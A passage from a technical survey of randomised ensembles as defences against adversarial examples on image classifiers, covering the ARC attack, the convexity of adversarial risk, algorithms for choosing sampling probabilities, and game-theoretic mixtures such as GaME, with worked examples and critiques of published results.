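where $w$ is the chance of drawing the first network and $q_i(\cdot)_y$ is the probability that network $i$ gives to the true class. Accuracy fell to 37.37%. A single adversarially trained network of the same design kept 45.08%.

The last two figures aren't quite comparable, because the single network faced only a 20-step PGD attack. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, an earlier paper by Dbouk and Shanbhag, allows a fairer comparison. It tests a pair of small ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and also tests the pair's first network alone, with PGD and with a new attack called ARC:

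| | PGD (averaged loss for the pair) | ARC |
|---|---|---|
| First network alone | 45.66% | 42.36% |
| Randomised pair | 61.10% | 40.71% |

Under the same attack, the pair is still 1.7 points worse than its first network, a much smaller gap than the nearly eight points suggested by Zhang and colleagues' figures.

### Why averaging the loss misses adversarial inputs

PGD on the averaged loss can miss the strongest attack even if it finds the input that maximises that loss. Suppose a randomised ensemble draws one of two simple classifiers with equal probability, and the attacker may move the input by a distance of at most 1. One classifier fails if the input moves more than 0.9 to the right, and the other if it moves more than 0.9 upwards. Moving the input right by 1 fools one classifier and halves the accuracy. But the averaged loss grows fastest along the diagonal, where the input moves only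 0.71 in each direction and fools neither classifier. If each classifier's score is its remaining distance to the boundary, the average logistic loss is 0.60 at the end of the diagonal and 0.54 at the end of the path to the right.

This may explain why, in the 2022 paper, the pair's measured accuracy was slightly higher with ten random restarts of PGD (62.95%) than without them (61.10%). Restarts normally strengthen PGD, but a more thorough search for a high average loss doesn't necessarily find more errors.

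ARC instead works on one member at a time and checks the effect on the whole ensemble. It visits the members from the most to the least probable, and for each one it does the following:

1. Approximate the member by a linear function near the current input, and use this to estimate the direction $g$ and the distance of its nearest decision boundary.
2. Form a candidate $\hat\delta=\gamma(\delta+\beta g)$ from the current perturbation $\delta$. The factor $\beta$ is just large enough for the candidate to fool this member according to the approximation, and $\gamma$ scales the result to the permitted size.
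3. Keep the candidate unless it raises the chance of a correct prediction.

The linear approximation of a deep network is accurate only near the current input, so ARC limits the size of its steps and repeats the full pass through the members, 20 times in the CIFAR-10 tests. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that, for linear classifiers with two classes, ARC finds a harmful perturbation whenever one exists and all members classify the original input correctly, though it may not be the most harmful one.

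A 2023 version of the ARC attack visits the members in random order, which works better when all members are equally probable. On nine CIFAR-10 ensembles, this change lowered measured accuracy by another 0.7 to 1.5 points.

### Why the risk is convex

A single perturbation of a given input fools a definite group of members. The chance of a wrong prediction is the total probability of that group, and the attacker picks the perturbation whose group has the highest total. If $\mathcal{G}(x)$ contains every group that some allowed perturbation can fool at input $x$, the adversarial risk with drawing probabilities $p$ is

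$$\eta(p)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\max_{G\in\mathcal{G}(x)}\;\sum_{i\in G}p_i$$

Although there are infinitely many perturbations, the $M$ members form at most $2^M$ groups, so there are finitely many sums, each linear in the probabilities. Their maximum is therefore convex and piecewise linear, meaning that its graph consists of flat pieces and bends only upwards. Averaging over the inputs preserves both properties. The argument works for any networks and any closed and bounded perturbation set.

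Because the problem is convex, choosing the probabilities is much easier than choosing a fixed number of members. A step-by-step search cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum, and at least one best solution always lies at a corner where flat pieces meet.

It also means the risk of a randomised ensemble is never higher than the weighted average of its members' risks. Averaging scores has no such guarantee. Dbouk and Shanbhag give an example with two inputs and two linear classifiers. Each classifier gets a different input right, with a score of 1, and the other wrong, with a score of −3. The average is −1 on both inputs, so the averaged ensemble is always wrong, while a classifier drawn at random is right half the time.

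### When mixing two models helps

With two models, every input belongs to one of five types. Let $s$ be the share of inputs where the attacker can fool either model, but never both with one perturbation. Let $b$ be the share where one perturbation fools both. On a share $a_1$, the attacker can fool only the first model, and on a share $a_2$ only the second. On the rest, neither model ever fails. If the ensemble draws the first model with probability $p$, its risk is

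$$\eta(p)=s\max(p,\,1-p)+b+a_1p+a_2(1-p)$$

The two models' own risks are $\eta_1=s+b+a_1$ and $\eta_2=s+b+a_2$. As $p$ increases, the risk changes at the rate $\eta_1-\eta_2-s$ as long as $p$ is below one half, and at the rate $\eta_1-\eta_2+s$ after that. The lowest point is therefore at one half if the first rate is negative and the second positive, which is the case exactly when

$$s>|\eta_1-\eta_2|$$

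The risk of the half-and-half mix is then $\tfrac12(\eta_1+\eta_2-s)$. If the condition fails, no mix beats the better model alone.

Suppose the models have risks of 0.50 and 0.52. If $s$ is 0.10, it exceeds the difference of 0.02, and mixing the models equally lowers the risk to $\tfrac12(1.02-0.10)=0.46$. If $s$ is only 0.01, the equal mix has a risk of 0.505, so using the first model alone is better.

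An unequal mix of the two models, such as 60 to 40, is never the single best choice, though it can tie with others when $s$ equals the difference exactly. Someone with two models therefore needs only three tests, one for each model and one for the equal mix.

In the toy pool of A, B, C and D, models A and D have risks of 0.4 and 0.5. On inputs 3 and 4, the attacker can fool either of them but not both at once, so $s$ is 0.2. The equal mix has a risk of 0.35, lower than A's 0.4, because the attacker has to choose which model to fool on those two inputs. A and C have no such inputs, so mixing them gains nothing, even though no perturbation fools both.

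The theorem also makes it possible to estimate $s$ for real networks, because $s$ equals twice the robust accuracy of the equal mix minus the robust accuracies of the two members. These are three pairs from the 2023 paper, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their second members come from BARRE, a method by Dbouk and Shanbhag that trains each new network on attacks against the whole randomised ensemble. The last column is calculated from the others:

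| Network type | Members alone | Equal mix | Implied $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 41.99%, 41.18% | 44.38% | 5.6% |
| MobileNetV1 | 46.22%, 44.56% | 48.32% | 5.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 48.72%, 46.48% | 50.51% | 5.8% |

These figures are estimates, because ARC gives only upper bounds on accuracy. But they suggest that even with training designed for the purpose, the attacker has to choose which network to fool on only about 6% of images. A second network more than six points weaker than the first would therefore be useless in such a pair.

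### Which condition the 2020 pair broke

The second network of the 2020 pair had no robustness on its own. In the ResNet-20 version, ARC fooled it on every test image, giving it a risk of 1, while the first network's risk was 0.576. Mixing the two could have helped only if $s$ had been above 0.424.

The best probabilities found in the search had the first network drawn about 90% of the time. At exactly 90%, the pair's 40.71% accuracy under ARC implies that $s$ was roughly 0.26, over four times as much useful disagreement as in the BARRE pairs. Training the second network on the first one's adversarial inputs therefore did produce different weaknesses, but the second network was too easy to fool for this to matter.

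The published accuracies were also impossible given the two members' own results. If the attacker can always fool the second network, the risk is at least $0.9\times0.576+0.1\times0.424=0.561$, even if no perturbation fools both networks. The pair's robust accuracy could therefore be at most 43.9%, but PGD on the averaged loss had given 61.10%. No choice of probabilities could have raised the pair's robust accuracy above 50%.

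This check takes little computation, since it only requires testing each member separately and seeing whether the ensemble's measured accuracy is higher than those results allow. It can also show when the stronger attack, ARC, overestimates robustness. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the first network of such a pair had 49.01% robust accuracy under ARC and the second had 0%, so the pair's robust accuracy cannot exceed 50%. ARC measured 52.01%, so it must have missed adversarial inputs on at least 2% of the images on average.

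Dbouk and Shanbhag also mention that if only the first member has any robustness, the ensemble needs at least $1/\eta_1$ members, rounded up, to beat it. The 2020 pair meets this condition at the risks given here, since an $\eta_1$ of around 0.55 or 0.58 requires two members, although Dbouk and Shanbhag write that the pair violated it too. The pair would violate it only if the first network's risk were below 0.5.

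### The limit for larger ensembles

For $M$ models sorted from the lowest risk $\eta_1$ to the highest $\eta_M$, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that any choice of probabilities satisfies

$$\eta(p)\;\ge\;\min_{k}\frac{\eta_k}{k}$$

The limit describes an ideal pool, in which no perturbation fools two models and every input that defeats a stronger model also defeats the weaker ones. If an ensemble draws equally among the $k$ best models in this pool, the attacker can cause an error with probability $1/k$ on a share $\eta_k$ of the inputs, so the ensemble's risk is $\eta_k/k$. The limit is the smallest value of $\eta_k/k$ over all $k$. One cannot prove a better bound from the individual risks alone.

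Take four models with risks of 0.42, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.90:

| $k$ | $\eta_k$ | $\eta_k/k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.225 |

The limit is about 0.167, at $k=3$, and the fourth model cannot lower it. From this comes a rule of thumb for admitting another model to an ensemble of $m$:

$$\eta_{m+1}\le\Big(1+\frac1m\Big)\eta_m$$

A fourth model would have to have a risk of at most $\tfrac43\times0.50\approx0.67$, and the one with 0.90 is far above that.

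The rule is strictly necessary only for the second model, whose risk must be at most twice the first one's. For later models, it can reject a useful one. Suppose two models are identical copies with a risk of 0.4, and a third has a risk of 0.7. The rule would reject the third model, because it allows a risk of at most 0.6. But if the third model fails on all the inputs where the copies fail, always under different perturbations, an equal mix of one copy and the third model has a risk of $\tfrac12(0.4+0.7-0.4)=0.35$, which is lower than the 0.4 of a copy alone.

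More often, the rule will be too lenient, because real pools are far from the ideal. Five ResNet-20 networks, adversarially trained independently, each have a risk of about 0.58, so the limit is about 0.12. The measured risk of the ensemble was 0.54 when each network was drawn equally often.

For three models, the best probabilities are always among ten candidates: each model alone, each pair in equal shares, one third each, and the three orderings of one half, one quarter and one quarter. The uneven mixes can matter. In a hypothetical example, the attacker can fool either the first model alone or the second and third together on half the inputs. On the other half, the first model is safe, and the attacker can fool either the second or the third, but not both. The first model's risk is 0.5, and adding only the second or only the third doesn't lower it, but probabilities of one half, one quarter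 and one quarter reduce it to 0.375. A procedure that added one model at a time and stopped when nothing improved would not find this mix.

### The optimal sampling algorithm

With more than three models the number of candidates grows too fast to test them all, so Dbouk and Shanbhag use a version of gradient descent for functions with corners, the subgradient method. The algorithm needs the trained models, an attack, a set of $n$ labelled images, a starting step size $a$ and a number of rounds $T$:

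1. Give all models the same probability.
2. Attack the randomised ensemble on every image, using the current probabilities.
3. For each model $i$, compute $g_i$, the share of the attacked images that it misclassifies.
4. Compute the ensemble's current risk, $\sum_i p_i g_i$, and remember the probabilities if this is the lowest value so far.
5. Lower each model's probability in proportion to its errors, and then move to the nearest valid set of probabilities (none negative, all adding up to 1): $$p^{(t+1)}=\Pi\Big(p^{(t)}-\frac{a}{t}\,g\Big)$$
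6. Return to step 2 until $T$ rounds are complete, and output the best probabilities found.

If the algorithm starts with probabilities of 0.8 for model A and 0.2 for model D from the toy pool, instead of equal probabilities, the attacker chooses to fool A, the more probable model, on inputs 3 and 4. A therefore fails on four inputs and D on three, which gives $g=(0.4,\,0.3)$ and a risk of 0.38. With $a=1$, subtracting $g$ from the probabilities gives 0.4 and −0.1. The nearest valid probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, which reduce the risk to 0.375. Later rounds move the probabilities towards the optimum of 0.5 each, where the risk is 0.35.

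The steps shrink as $1/t$, so progress is slow. In this example, reaching one half would take over 200 rounds. If the attack always finds the worst perturbation, the distance from the lowest possible risk on the $n$ images is at most

$$\frac{\|p^{(1)}-p^*\|^2+Ma^2\sum_{t=1}^{T}1/t^2}{2a\sum_{t=1}^{T}1/t}$$

where $p^*$ is the best set of probabilities. This goes to zero, but only because the sum in the denominator grows without limit, and it grows about as slowly as the logarithm of $T$. Take five models whose best probabilities are one quarter each for four of them and zero for the fifth. After ten rounds, the number Dbouk and Shanbhag used within BARRE, even the ideal step size guarantees only that the risk is within 0.21 of the optimum. In practice, the equal starting point probably does much of the work. It is the ideal choice if the models are about equally strong and equally related,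 and the authors also found that it performed well.

The number of attacks depends on the number of images and rounds, not on the number of possible sets. Ten rounds on 4,500 images would take 45,000 attacks for the seven networks of Devvrit and colleagues. Twenty networks would take the same number, but each attack would have to run through all twenty. The algorithm can give any number of models a probability of zero, so the size of the ensemble does not need to be fixed in advance.

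### Where the algorithm changed the result

The 2023 paper reports three cases in which the algorithm's probabilities were better than equal ones. All involve networks trained with MRBoost, Zhang and colleagues' method, which trains members one after another for an ensemble that averages their outputs:

| Dataset and network type | Members | Equal probabilities | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV1 | 5 | 48.05% | 48.91% |
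| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV1 | 5 | 24.76% | 25.95% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 4 | 24.04% | 25.65% |

In the first case, the algorithm gave the fifth network a probability of zero. The paper lists six probabilities for the five networks, five of 0.25 and one of zero, which add up to 1.25. Presumably one 0.25 is a misprint and the other four networks each have a probability of 0.25.

The five networks had individual robust accuracies of 46.22%, 44.52%, 42.03%, 39.36% and 33.40%. The fifth, though clearly the weakest, still easily met the rule of thumb, since its risk of 0.67 is well below the permitted 0.76. Removing it also raised clean accuracy from 76.70% to 78.65%.

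With four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, MRBoost reached 51.82% with both the algorithm's probabilities and equal probabilities. The algorithm also kept every member of the BARRE ensembles and of the ensembles of independently trained networks. So in these experiments it mainly helped by detecting members that were too weak. When the members were similarly strong, drawing them equally often did about as well.

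The independently trained networks come closest to a pool of existing models. Within each type, they shared an architecture and a training method and differed in their random starting weights:

| Network type on CIFAR-10 | One network | Random draw, independent | Random draw, BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, five members | 41.99% | 45.77% | 47.35% |
| MobileNetV1, five members | 46.22% | 49.57% | 49.91% |
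| ResNet-18, four members | 48.72% | 51.43% | 52.13% |

The random draw gained 2.7 to 3.8 points without any special training, and BARRE added another 0.3 to 1.6. None of these experiments used a pool of models trained with different methods, which is where Devvrit and colleagues found the least similar perturbations.

The choice between drawing one member at random and combining all members' outputs depends partly on computation. With four members, random draws from BARRE ensembles came within 0.1 points of averaged MRBoost ensembles on CIFAR-10, using a quarter of the computation per prediction. But combining outputs can be far more robust when the right members are available. In the toy pool, a vote of A, C and D is right on 90% of inputs under the worst perturbation, while the best random draw from the whole pool reaches about 67%.

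### What the algorithm optimises with a weaker attack

The proof of optimality assumes an attack that finds the worst perturbation for every image and every set of probabilities. No such attack exists for large networks. Dbouk and Shanbhag acknowledge this and suggest ARC as a good substitute.

With a weaker attack, the algorithm works towards a low measured risk, but the true risk can be quite different. If the attack always picks the worst entry from a fixed list of perturbations, the measured risk is still convex, and the algorithm approaches the best probabilities against that list. But the perturbations that ARC or PGD finds can change irregularly as the probabilities change. The measured risk may then not be convex, so the guarantee no longer applies even to the measured risk.

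The danger is greatest when the attack misses more of one model's errors than of another's. Suppose gradient masking in D causes an attack on A and D to find only one of D's five errors, the one on input 3. Drawing D every time then has a measured accuracy of 90%, higher than that of any mix, so the algorithm would shift all the probability to D. But D's true robust accuracy is 50%, compared with 65% for the equal mix.

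The 2020 pair gave a similar result. A search over sampling probabilities, scored with PGD on the averaged loss, selected a split of about 90% to 10% between the two networks. When the 2022 paper repeated the search with ARC, the best choice was to use the first network every time.

The choice of attack can also reverse the order of ensembles made entirely of adversarially trained networks. These are the results for equal draws from four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10:

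| Training of the members | PGD on averaged probabilities | ARC in random order |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 54.49% | 51.43% |
| MRBoost | 54.23% | 51.82% |
| BARRE | 54.07% | 52.13% |

The differences are less than a point in either column, so they may be partly due to sampling error. But an algorithm that used the PGD scores would have picked the ensemble that does worst under the stronger attack. The gap between the attacks is much smaller than for the 2020 pair, because every member here is somewhat robust on its own. For three networks trained with DVERGE and without adversarial training, accuracy fell from 43.36% under PGD on the averaged loss to 14.88% under ARC.

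The published version of the algorithm chooses the probabilities on the training set, where networks can be far more robust than on new images. For example, one BARRE pair whose second network was trained on ARC's perturbations was much more robust on the training images than on the test images, where it did worse than a pair trained with PGD. For a pool of finished models, it would be safer to choose the probabilities on images that were not used to train any of them, and to run the final test on a separate set.

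### Work since 2023

*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) gives more evidence that the reliability of a standard attack depends on the members. In ensembles of diverse networks, the members' average accuracy under PGD ranged from 30% to 52%, depending on the strength of their adversarial training. A 50-step PGD attack on one randomised ensemble, without averaging over the draws, left accuracy close to 65%. AutoAttack brought it slightly below the members' average, but was ineffective against other randomised ensembles in the study. Plain PGD worked very well on ensembles of ordinarily trained networks that shared one architecture, because its perturbations transferred to every member.

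The AutoAttack result looks a little too low. By convexity, the true robust accuracy of an ensemble that draws its members with equal probability can't be below the average of their true robust accuracies. Either PGD overstated the members' accuracy, or AutoAttack sometimes counted an unlucky draw as a successful perturbation.

A random draw can also defeat an attack without making the classifier more robust. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024) combines networks trained on encrypted images, without adversarial training, and draws among them at random. The ensemble withstood Square Attack, which had succeeded against the same kind of ensemble without the random draw. But drawing again for every query adds noise to the scores that Square Attack uses to guide its search, so the result is weak evidence of robustness to the worst perturbation.

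*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) instead removes the randomness from robust classifiers that add random noise to their input. It proves that a deterministic classifier built from enough random draws, fixed in advance, very probably has a closely related adversarial loss. For a randomised ensemble, a simpler argument shows that a vote weighted by the members' probabilities has at most twice the risk of drawing one member at random. If the vote is wrong, the members that are wrong must hold at least half the total probability, so a random draw would also be wrong at least half the time. This bound guarantees nothing for most of the CIFAR-10 ensembles of 2023, because their measured risks are above one half, but it would become useful for a pool strong enough to bring the risk of the draw well below that.

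## Choosing a mixture against a fixed list of attacks

Dbouk and Shanbhag's algorithm attacks the whole randomised ensemble again whenever the probabilities of drawing each model change. It takes less computation to run a fixed list of attacks once, record how well each defence does against each attack, and work out the best probabilities from that record. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method called GaME, which treats this choice as a game between an attacker and a defender that a standard solver can solve exactly. Only two of the seven defences in the paper's CIFAR-10 pool used adversarial training, so the results don't carry over to a pool of adversarially trained models.

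### The table and the linear program

Each row of the table is a defence, or a group of defences that vote. Each column is an attack together with its target, so PGD on one network and PGD on another are two columns. The entry is the share of $N$ images that row $d$ still classifies correctly after attack $a$:

$$R_{d,a}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[F_d(x_i+\delta_{a,i})=y_i\big]$$

Here $\delta_{a,i}$ is the perturbation that attack $a$ produces for image $i$. The defender draws a row at random, and the attacker picks a column without knowing the draw. The game is zero-sum because each point of accuracy the defender gains is a point the attacker loses.

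Take two defences and two attacks:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Defence 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

A defender who always uses the same defence gets an accuracy of 0.3, because the attacker picks the attack that works better against it. If the defender draws defence 1 with probability $p$, the accuracy is $0.8-0.5p$ under attack 1 and $0.3+0.5p$ under attack 2. At $p=0.5$, both are 0.55, and any other value of $p$ makes one of them lower. The even mixture therefore guarantees 0.55 against these two attacks.

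With more rows and columns, a linear program finds the best probabilities $\lambda_d$ and the guarantee $r$:

$$\max_{\lambda,\,r}\; r\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_d \lambda_d R_{d,a}\ge r\ \text{ for every attack } a,\qquad \sum_d\lambda_d=1,\quad \lambda_d\ge 0$$

Each attack adds the constraint that the mixture's accuracy under that attack must be at least $r$. The problem is linear, so solvers handle large tables quickly. The dual program gives the attacker's best mixture of attacks and has the same optimal value of $r$. At least one best mixture uses no more rows than there are attacks, so two rows are enough for two attacks, however large the pool.

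Adding a third attack that leaves each defence at 0.4 lowers the guarantee from 0.55 to 0.4, because every mixture of the two defences scores 0.4 under it. Any $p$ between 0.2 and 0.8 reaches this value, so the even mixture is no longer the only optimal one. The new attack is weaker against each defence than the best of the old attacks, which leaves 0.3, but it is the strongest against the even mixture because it harms both defences at once. The solution is optimal only against the attacks in the table, and a list of attacks that each target one defence omits the most dangerous ones.

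The best mixture can also show that the table describes too weak an attacker. If the second row were 0.7 and 0.4, it would draw defence 1 with probability 0.375. But Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that, for two deterministic classifiers, an uneven mixture is never the single best choice against the worst perturbation of each input, so the attacks in the table would have to be weaker than those perturbations.

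Some tables need no mixing. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) compares defences against attacks that query a network for its output scores, and the paper's own defence has by far the highest worst score. The paper calls this result a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side could do better by changing only its own. The highest worst score isn't enough to establish this, because no other defence in the table may do better against the attack that produces that score. The two-by-two table above has no equilibrium of this kind, since the defender gains by switching where the accuracy is 0.3 and the attacker gains by switching where it is 0.8.

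### The pool and the attacks

The table lists the seven defences in the first version's CIFAR-10 pool. The last column gives each defence's accuracy under the study's strongest attack on it, at a pixel limit of 0.031. The accuracies are for 1,000 images that the defences classified correctly before the attack.

| Defence | How it works | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| FAT, ResNet | adversarial training that stops each attack once it succeeds | 52.0% |
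| FAT, vision transformer | the same training on another architecture | 25.0% |
| BaRT-5 | five random image transformations before classification | 15.0% |
| Trash is Treasure | alters the image by attacking one network, then classifies it with another | 8.6% |
| BaRT-1 | one random image transformation | 3.4% |
| Spiking network, trained directly | units that communicate in pulses | 1.6% |
| Spiking network, converted | weights taken from an ordinary network | 0.0% |

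Rathbun and colleagues used APGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD from AutoAttack, against defences without random components. For defences with random components, they developed MIME, which averages the gradient over several random draws of the defence's transformations. Trash is Treasure kept 68.2% accuracy under APGD but about 10% under MIME, so leaving out MIME would have greatly overstated its robustness. The game used a short version of MIME to save time. A longer version lowered BaRT-5's accuracy from 15.5% to 8.22%.

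The study also attacked every pair of defences using a weighted sum of their gradients, with weights chosen so that the perturbation works on both. Seven single attacks and 21 pair attacks make 28 columns. The rows can be voting groups of any size, which gives 127 groups for seven defences. As in Devvrit and colleagues' method, every group's score can be computed from its members' stored outputs.

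No attack targets three or more defences at once. Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues (2025) explain in the journal version that the pair attack scales poorly beyond two defences because it requires so much computation. Every perturbation in the table therefore targets too few members to defeat a vote of five, and the table probably overstates the robustness of large groups more than that of small ones.

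### Three versions of the results

The paper defines a mixture's robustness as its accuracy under whichever listed attack hurts it most. The authors computed the probabilities on 800 images and measured the result on 200 others, with the same attacks. These are the results of the first two versions:

| Version | Dataset | Best single defence | Mixture | Mixture that can reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
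| November 2022 | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 63.5% | |
| November 2022 | Tiny ImageNet | 10.62% | 44.5% | |
| April 2023 | CIFAR-10 | 45% | 63% | 82.31% |
| April 2023 | Tiny ImageNet | 11% | 24.5% | 57.40% |

With 200 test images, the standard error is about 3.4 points, so an 18-point lead on CIFAR-10 is far more than noise. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the mixture lost 20 points between the two versions, while the best single defence barely changed. The later version added attacks to the list. Other changes may have contributed, but one would expect such a drop if the added attacks work on several members at once.

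The April 2023 version of *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts* takes its headline gains from the last column, about 37 points on CIFAR-10 and 46 on Tiny ImageNet. The paper matches the two gains to opposite datasets in its introduction and conclusion. It also gives the Tiny ImageNet gain as 45.65 points, although 57.40 minus 11 is 46.4. The 96.2% clean accuracy it reports for CIFAR-10 comes from a different setting than the 63%.

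In a mixture that can reject, the drawn group votes on the class. If the vote is tied for first place, the mixture outputs a special label that marks the input as adversarial, and the attack counts as a failure. To succeed against a group of two, the attacker has to make both members choose the same wrong class. This is harder than causing a mutual error as Amir and colleagues define it, because the two wrong answers in a mutual error may differ.

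These scores are not robust accuracies in the sense used for the other selection methods, because the rejected images have no correct answer. A classifier that rejected every input would score 100%, and the 82.31% does not measure how often the mixture gives the right class under attack. Rejection also lowers clean accuracy, and whoever runs the system has to handle the rejected inputs in some other way. This may be worthwhile for a service that can pass doubtful cases to a person.

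An attack designed for this rule can also undo much of the protection. Mahmood and colleagues built one, MAGE-D, which first runs the pair attack and, if that fails, pushes the other members towards the wrong class that one member already predicts. They tested it on a rejecting ensemble of undefended networks on Tiny ImageNet. The ensemble answered correctly or rejected the input 83% of the time under the pair attack alone, but 0% of the time under MAGE-D.

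The journal version added a much stronger member, a Wide ResNet adversarially trained on extra images generated by a diffusion model. The pool grew to eight defences and the list to 64 attacks on CIFAR-10, with both kinds of pair attack. The new network alone had 70% robust accuracy. The mixture with rejection reached 88% but lost 7.2 points of clean accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, the mixture gained 27 points in robustness and, judging by the paper's combined scores, lost about eight in clean accuracy.

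Most of the CIFAR-10 gain over an untuned vote probably comes from rejection rather than from the linear program. The rejecting mixture beat a uniform choice with ordinary voting by 30.1 points, but that baseline couldn't reject. Testing a uniform mixture that could reject would have separated the two effects. Without rejection, the advantage on Tiny ImageNet is small. The best GaME mixture with ordinary voting has a combined score, the average of clean and robust accuracy, of 49.30%, compared with 47.25% for the diffusion-trained network alone.

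### Members that fall to near zero alone

The April 2023 mixture has a 27% chance of drawing a network with 0% robust accuracy. This makes sense given the table, because an attack on one of the adversarially trained networks often doesn't fool the weak network, and an attack on the weak network hardly affects the strong ones. Both adversarially trained networks still correctly classified over 99% of the adversarial images made for BaRT-1.

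If a single perturbation could harm every member as much as that member's own worst attack, the mixture would score only about 21.5%, less than half the 45% of the best single defence. The mixture's true robust accuracy on the same images could therefore be far below 63%. The limit from the previous section, which settled the question for the randomised pair of 2020, doesn't settle it here, because seven members with the risks listed above could in theory bring the risk of a random draw down to about 14% if no perturbation fooled two of them.

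There is reason to expect a result nearer the lower end, because networks without adversarial training are usually fooled by perturbations much smaller than 8/255. An attacker can therefore use a small part of the allowed change on the weak members and most of it on the strong one. The pair attacks test this for two defences at a time, but the mixture spreads its probability over more than two. If every member of the pool were adversarially trained, it would be harder to fool several at once this way, and the table might be more accurate. Nobody seems to have published a GaME mixture for such a pool.

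Weak members can be worth including when the attacker cannot see the models. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) solves similar games on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in which the attacker prepares perturbations on a substitute network and relies on them transferring to the defender's network. Where the best solution was a mixture, the defender used an undefended network between 0.83% and 21.53% of the time, depending on the attack and the dataset. An attacker who prepares for a defended target may do poorly against an undefended one, and vice versa. But worst-case accuracy assumes an attacker who knows every member, and such an attacker can easily fool an undefended network.

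### The worst attack overall and the worst attack for each image

The linear program makes the attacker use one attack for the whole dataset. A real attacker can try every attack on each image and keep the one that works best, as AutoAttack does. This can change the result even without any new attack. Suppose that the two-by-two table from the beginning came from these ten images:

| | Images that fool defence 1 | Images that fool defence 2 |
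|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 1 to 7 | 6 and 7 |
| Attack 2 | 9 and 10 | 4 to 10 |

The accuracies are still 0.3 and 0.8, and the program still gives an even mixture with a guarantee of 0.55. An attacker who can choose a different attack for each image can fool both defences on images 6, 7, 9 and 10, and one defence on each of the other six. The even mixture's accuracy is then 0.30, the same as defence 2 alone, and no mixture does better. All the apparent benefit therefore came from restricting the attacker to one attack for all images.

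Mahmood and colleagues' second method, Ada-GaME, optimises against this stronger attacker. For image $i$, let $R^i_{a,d}$ be the probability that defence $d$ is right on the version made by attack $a$. The method solves

$$\min_{\lambda}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_a\Big(1-\sum_d R^i_{a,d}\lambda_d\Big)$$

This is the adversarial risk of the previous section, restricted to the perturbations on the list, and it is convex for the same reason. The authors minimise it by gradient steps and stop when no step size lowers the risk. They set the gradient to zero wherever two attacks tie, so the search could stop at a corner that isn't the optimum. A linear program would avoid this problem. It would give each image its own variable $t_i$, require $t_i\ge 1-\sum_d R^i_{a,d}\lambda_d$ for every attack, and minimise the average of the $t_i$. With 800 images and 64 attacks, it would have 51,200 such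 constraints, which ordinary solvers can easily handle.

Under this attacker, the rejecting mixture scored lower but still beat the best uniform ensemble. On CIFAR-10, its average of clean and robust accuracy fell from 88.55% to 76%, while the best uniform ensemble scored 57.55%. On Tiny ImageNet, it fell from 56.60% to 46.75%, while the best uniform ensemble scored 38.05%. The paper's text gives the lead on Tiny ImageNet as 12.1 points, but the lead over the best uniform ensemble is 8.7 points. Without rejection, every optimised mixture on Tiny ImageNet did worse than the best uniform ensemble.

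The authors left single defences out of this comparison, arguing that people don't usually design or evaluate them for such an attacker. Yet under the strongest single attack on it, the diffusion-trained network had combined scores of 83.15% on CIFAR-10 and 47.25% on Tiny ImageNet, higher than the mixture's 76% and 46.75%. Choosing the attack for each image would lower the single network's scores too. On CIFAR-10, though, its robust accuracy would have to fall from 70% to below about 56% for the mixture to score higher, and most of the attacks on the list target other defences. The best single network would therefore probably have beaten the mixture on CIFAR-10, even though only the mixture could reject inputs.

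Mahmood and colleagues call this attacker adaptive, but it can only choose from the list. It cannot design a new perturbation for the mixture.

### When average accuracy picks the wrong candidate

Averaging over the listed attacks is a third possible goal, and it asks the least of a defence. In the next example, three attacks on two candidate ensembles, P and Q, fool the following of ten inputs:

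| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Attack 2 | 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Attack 3 | 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Average accuracy over attacks | 80% | 70% |
| Accuracy under the worst single attack | 80% | 70% |
| Accuracy under the worst attack for each input | 40% | 70% |

P has higher average accuracy than Q, and higher accuracy under the worst single attack. But an attacker who tries all three attacks on every input fools P on six inputs and Q on only three. P's errors are spread across different attacks, so P does well on any score that treats the attacks separately.

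The average is the right goal if the defender knows how often each attack will occur and the attackers don't adjust. In the thesis *Mixed Bayesian Stackelberg Strategies for Robust Adversarial Classifiers*, Quadri (2025) studies a related game in which the defender faces several types of attacker and commits first to a mixed strategy. The defender chooses the best mixture for an assumed distribution of attacks. If the defender expects a damaging attack to be rare, that mixture may be quite vulnerable to it.

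Only the per-input goal is suitable for worst-case accuracy. It still gives an upper bound on that accuracy, because the list contains only a few of the allowed perturbations, but the bound is at least as tight as those from the other two goals.

### CARE and Bayesian optimisation

*CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) applies the per-input goal to computer security, where the inputs are records of network traffic, programs or web links, and the attacker wants a malicious one to pass as harmless. It adversarially trains a detector on several attacks at once, using weights that determine how much each attack counts in training. CARE does not select ensemble members from a pool, but its objective and search would also work for members' weights.

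For $n$ attacks and $c$ samples, the objective is the share of samples that the detector $f$ still classifies correctly after every one of the attacks:

$$\mathrm{DSR}_{\text{all}}=\frac{1}{c}\sum_{j=1}^{c}\ \prod_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[f(A_i(x_j))=y_j\big]$$

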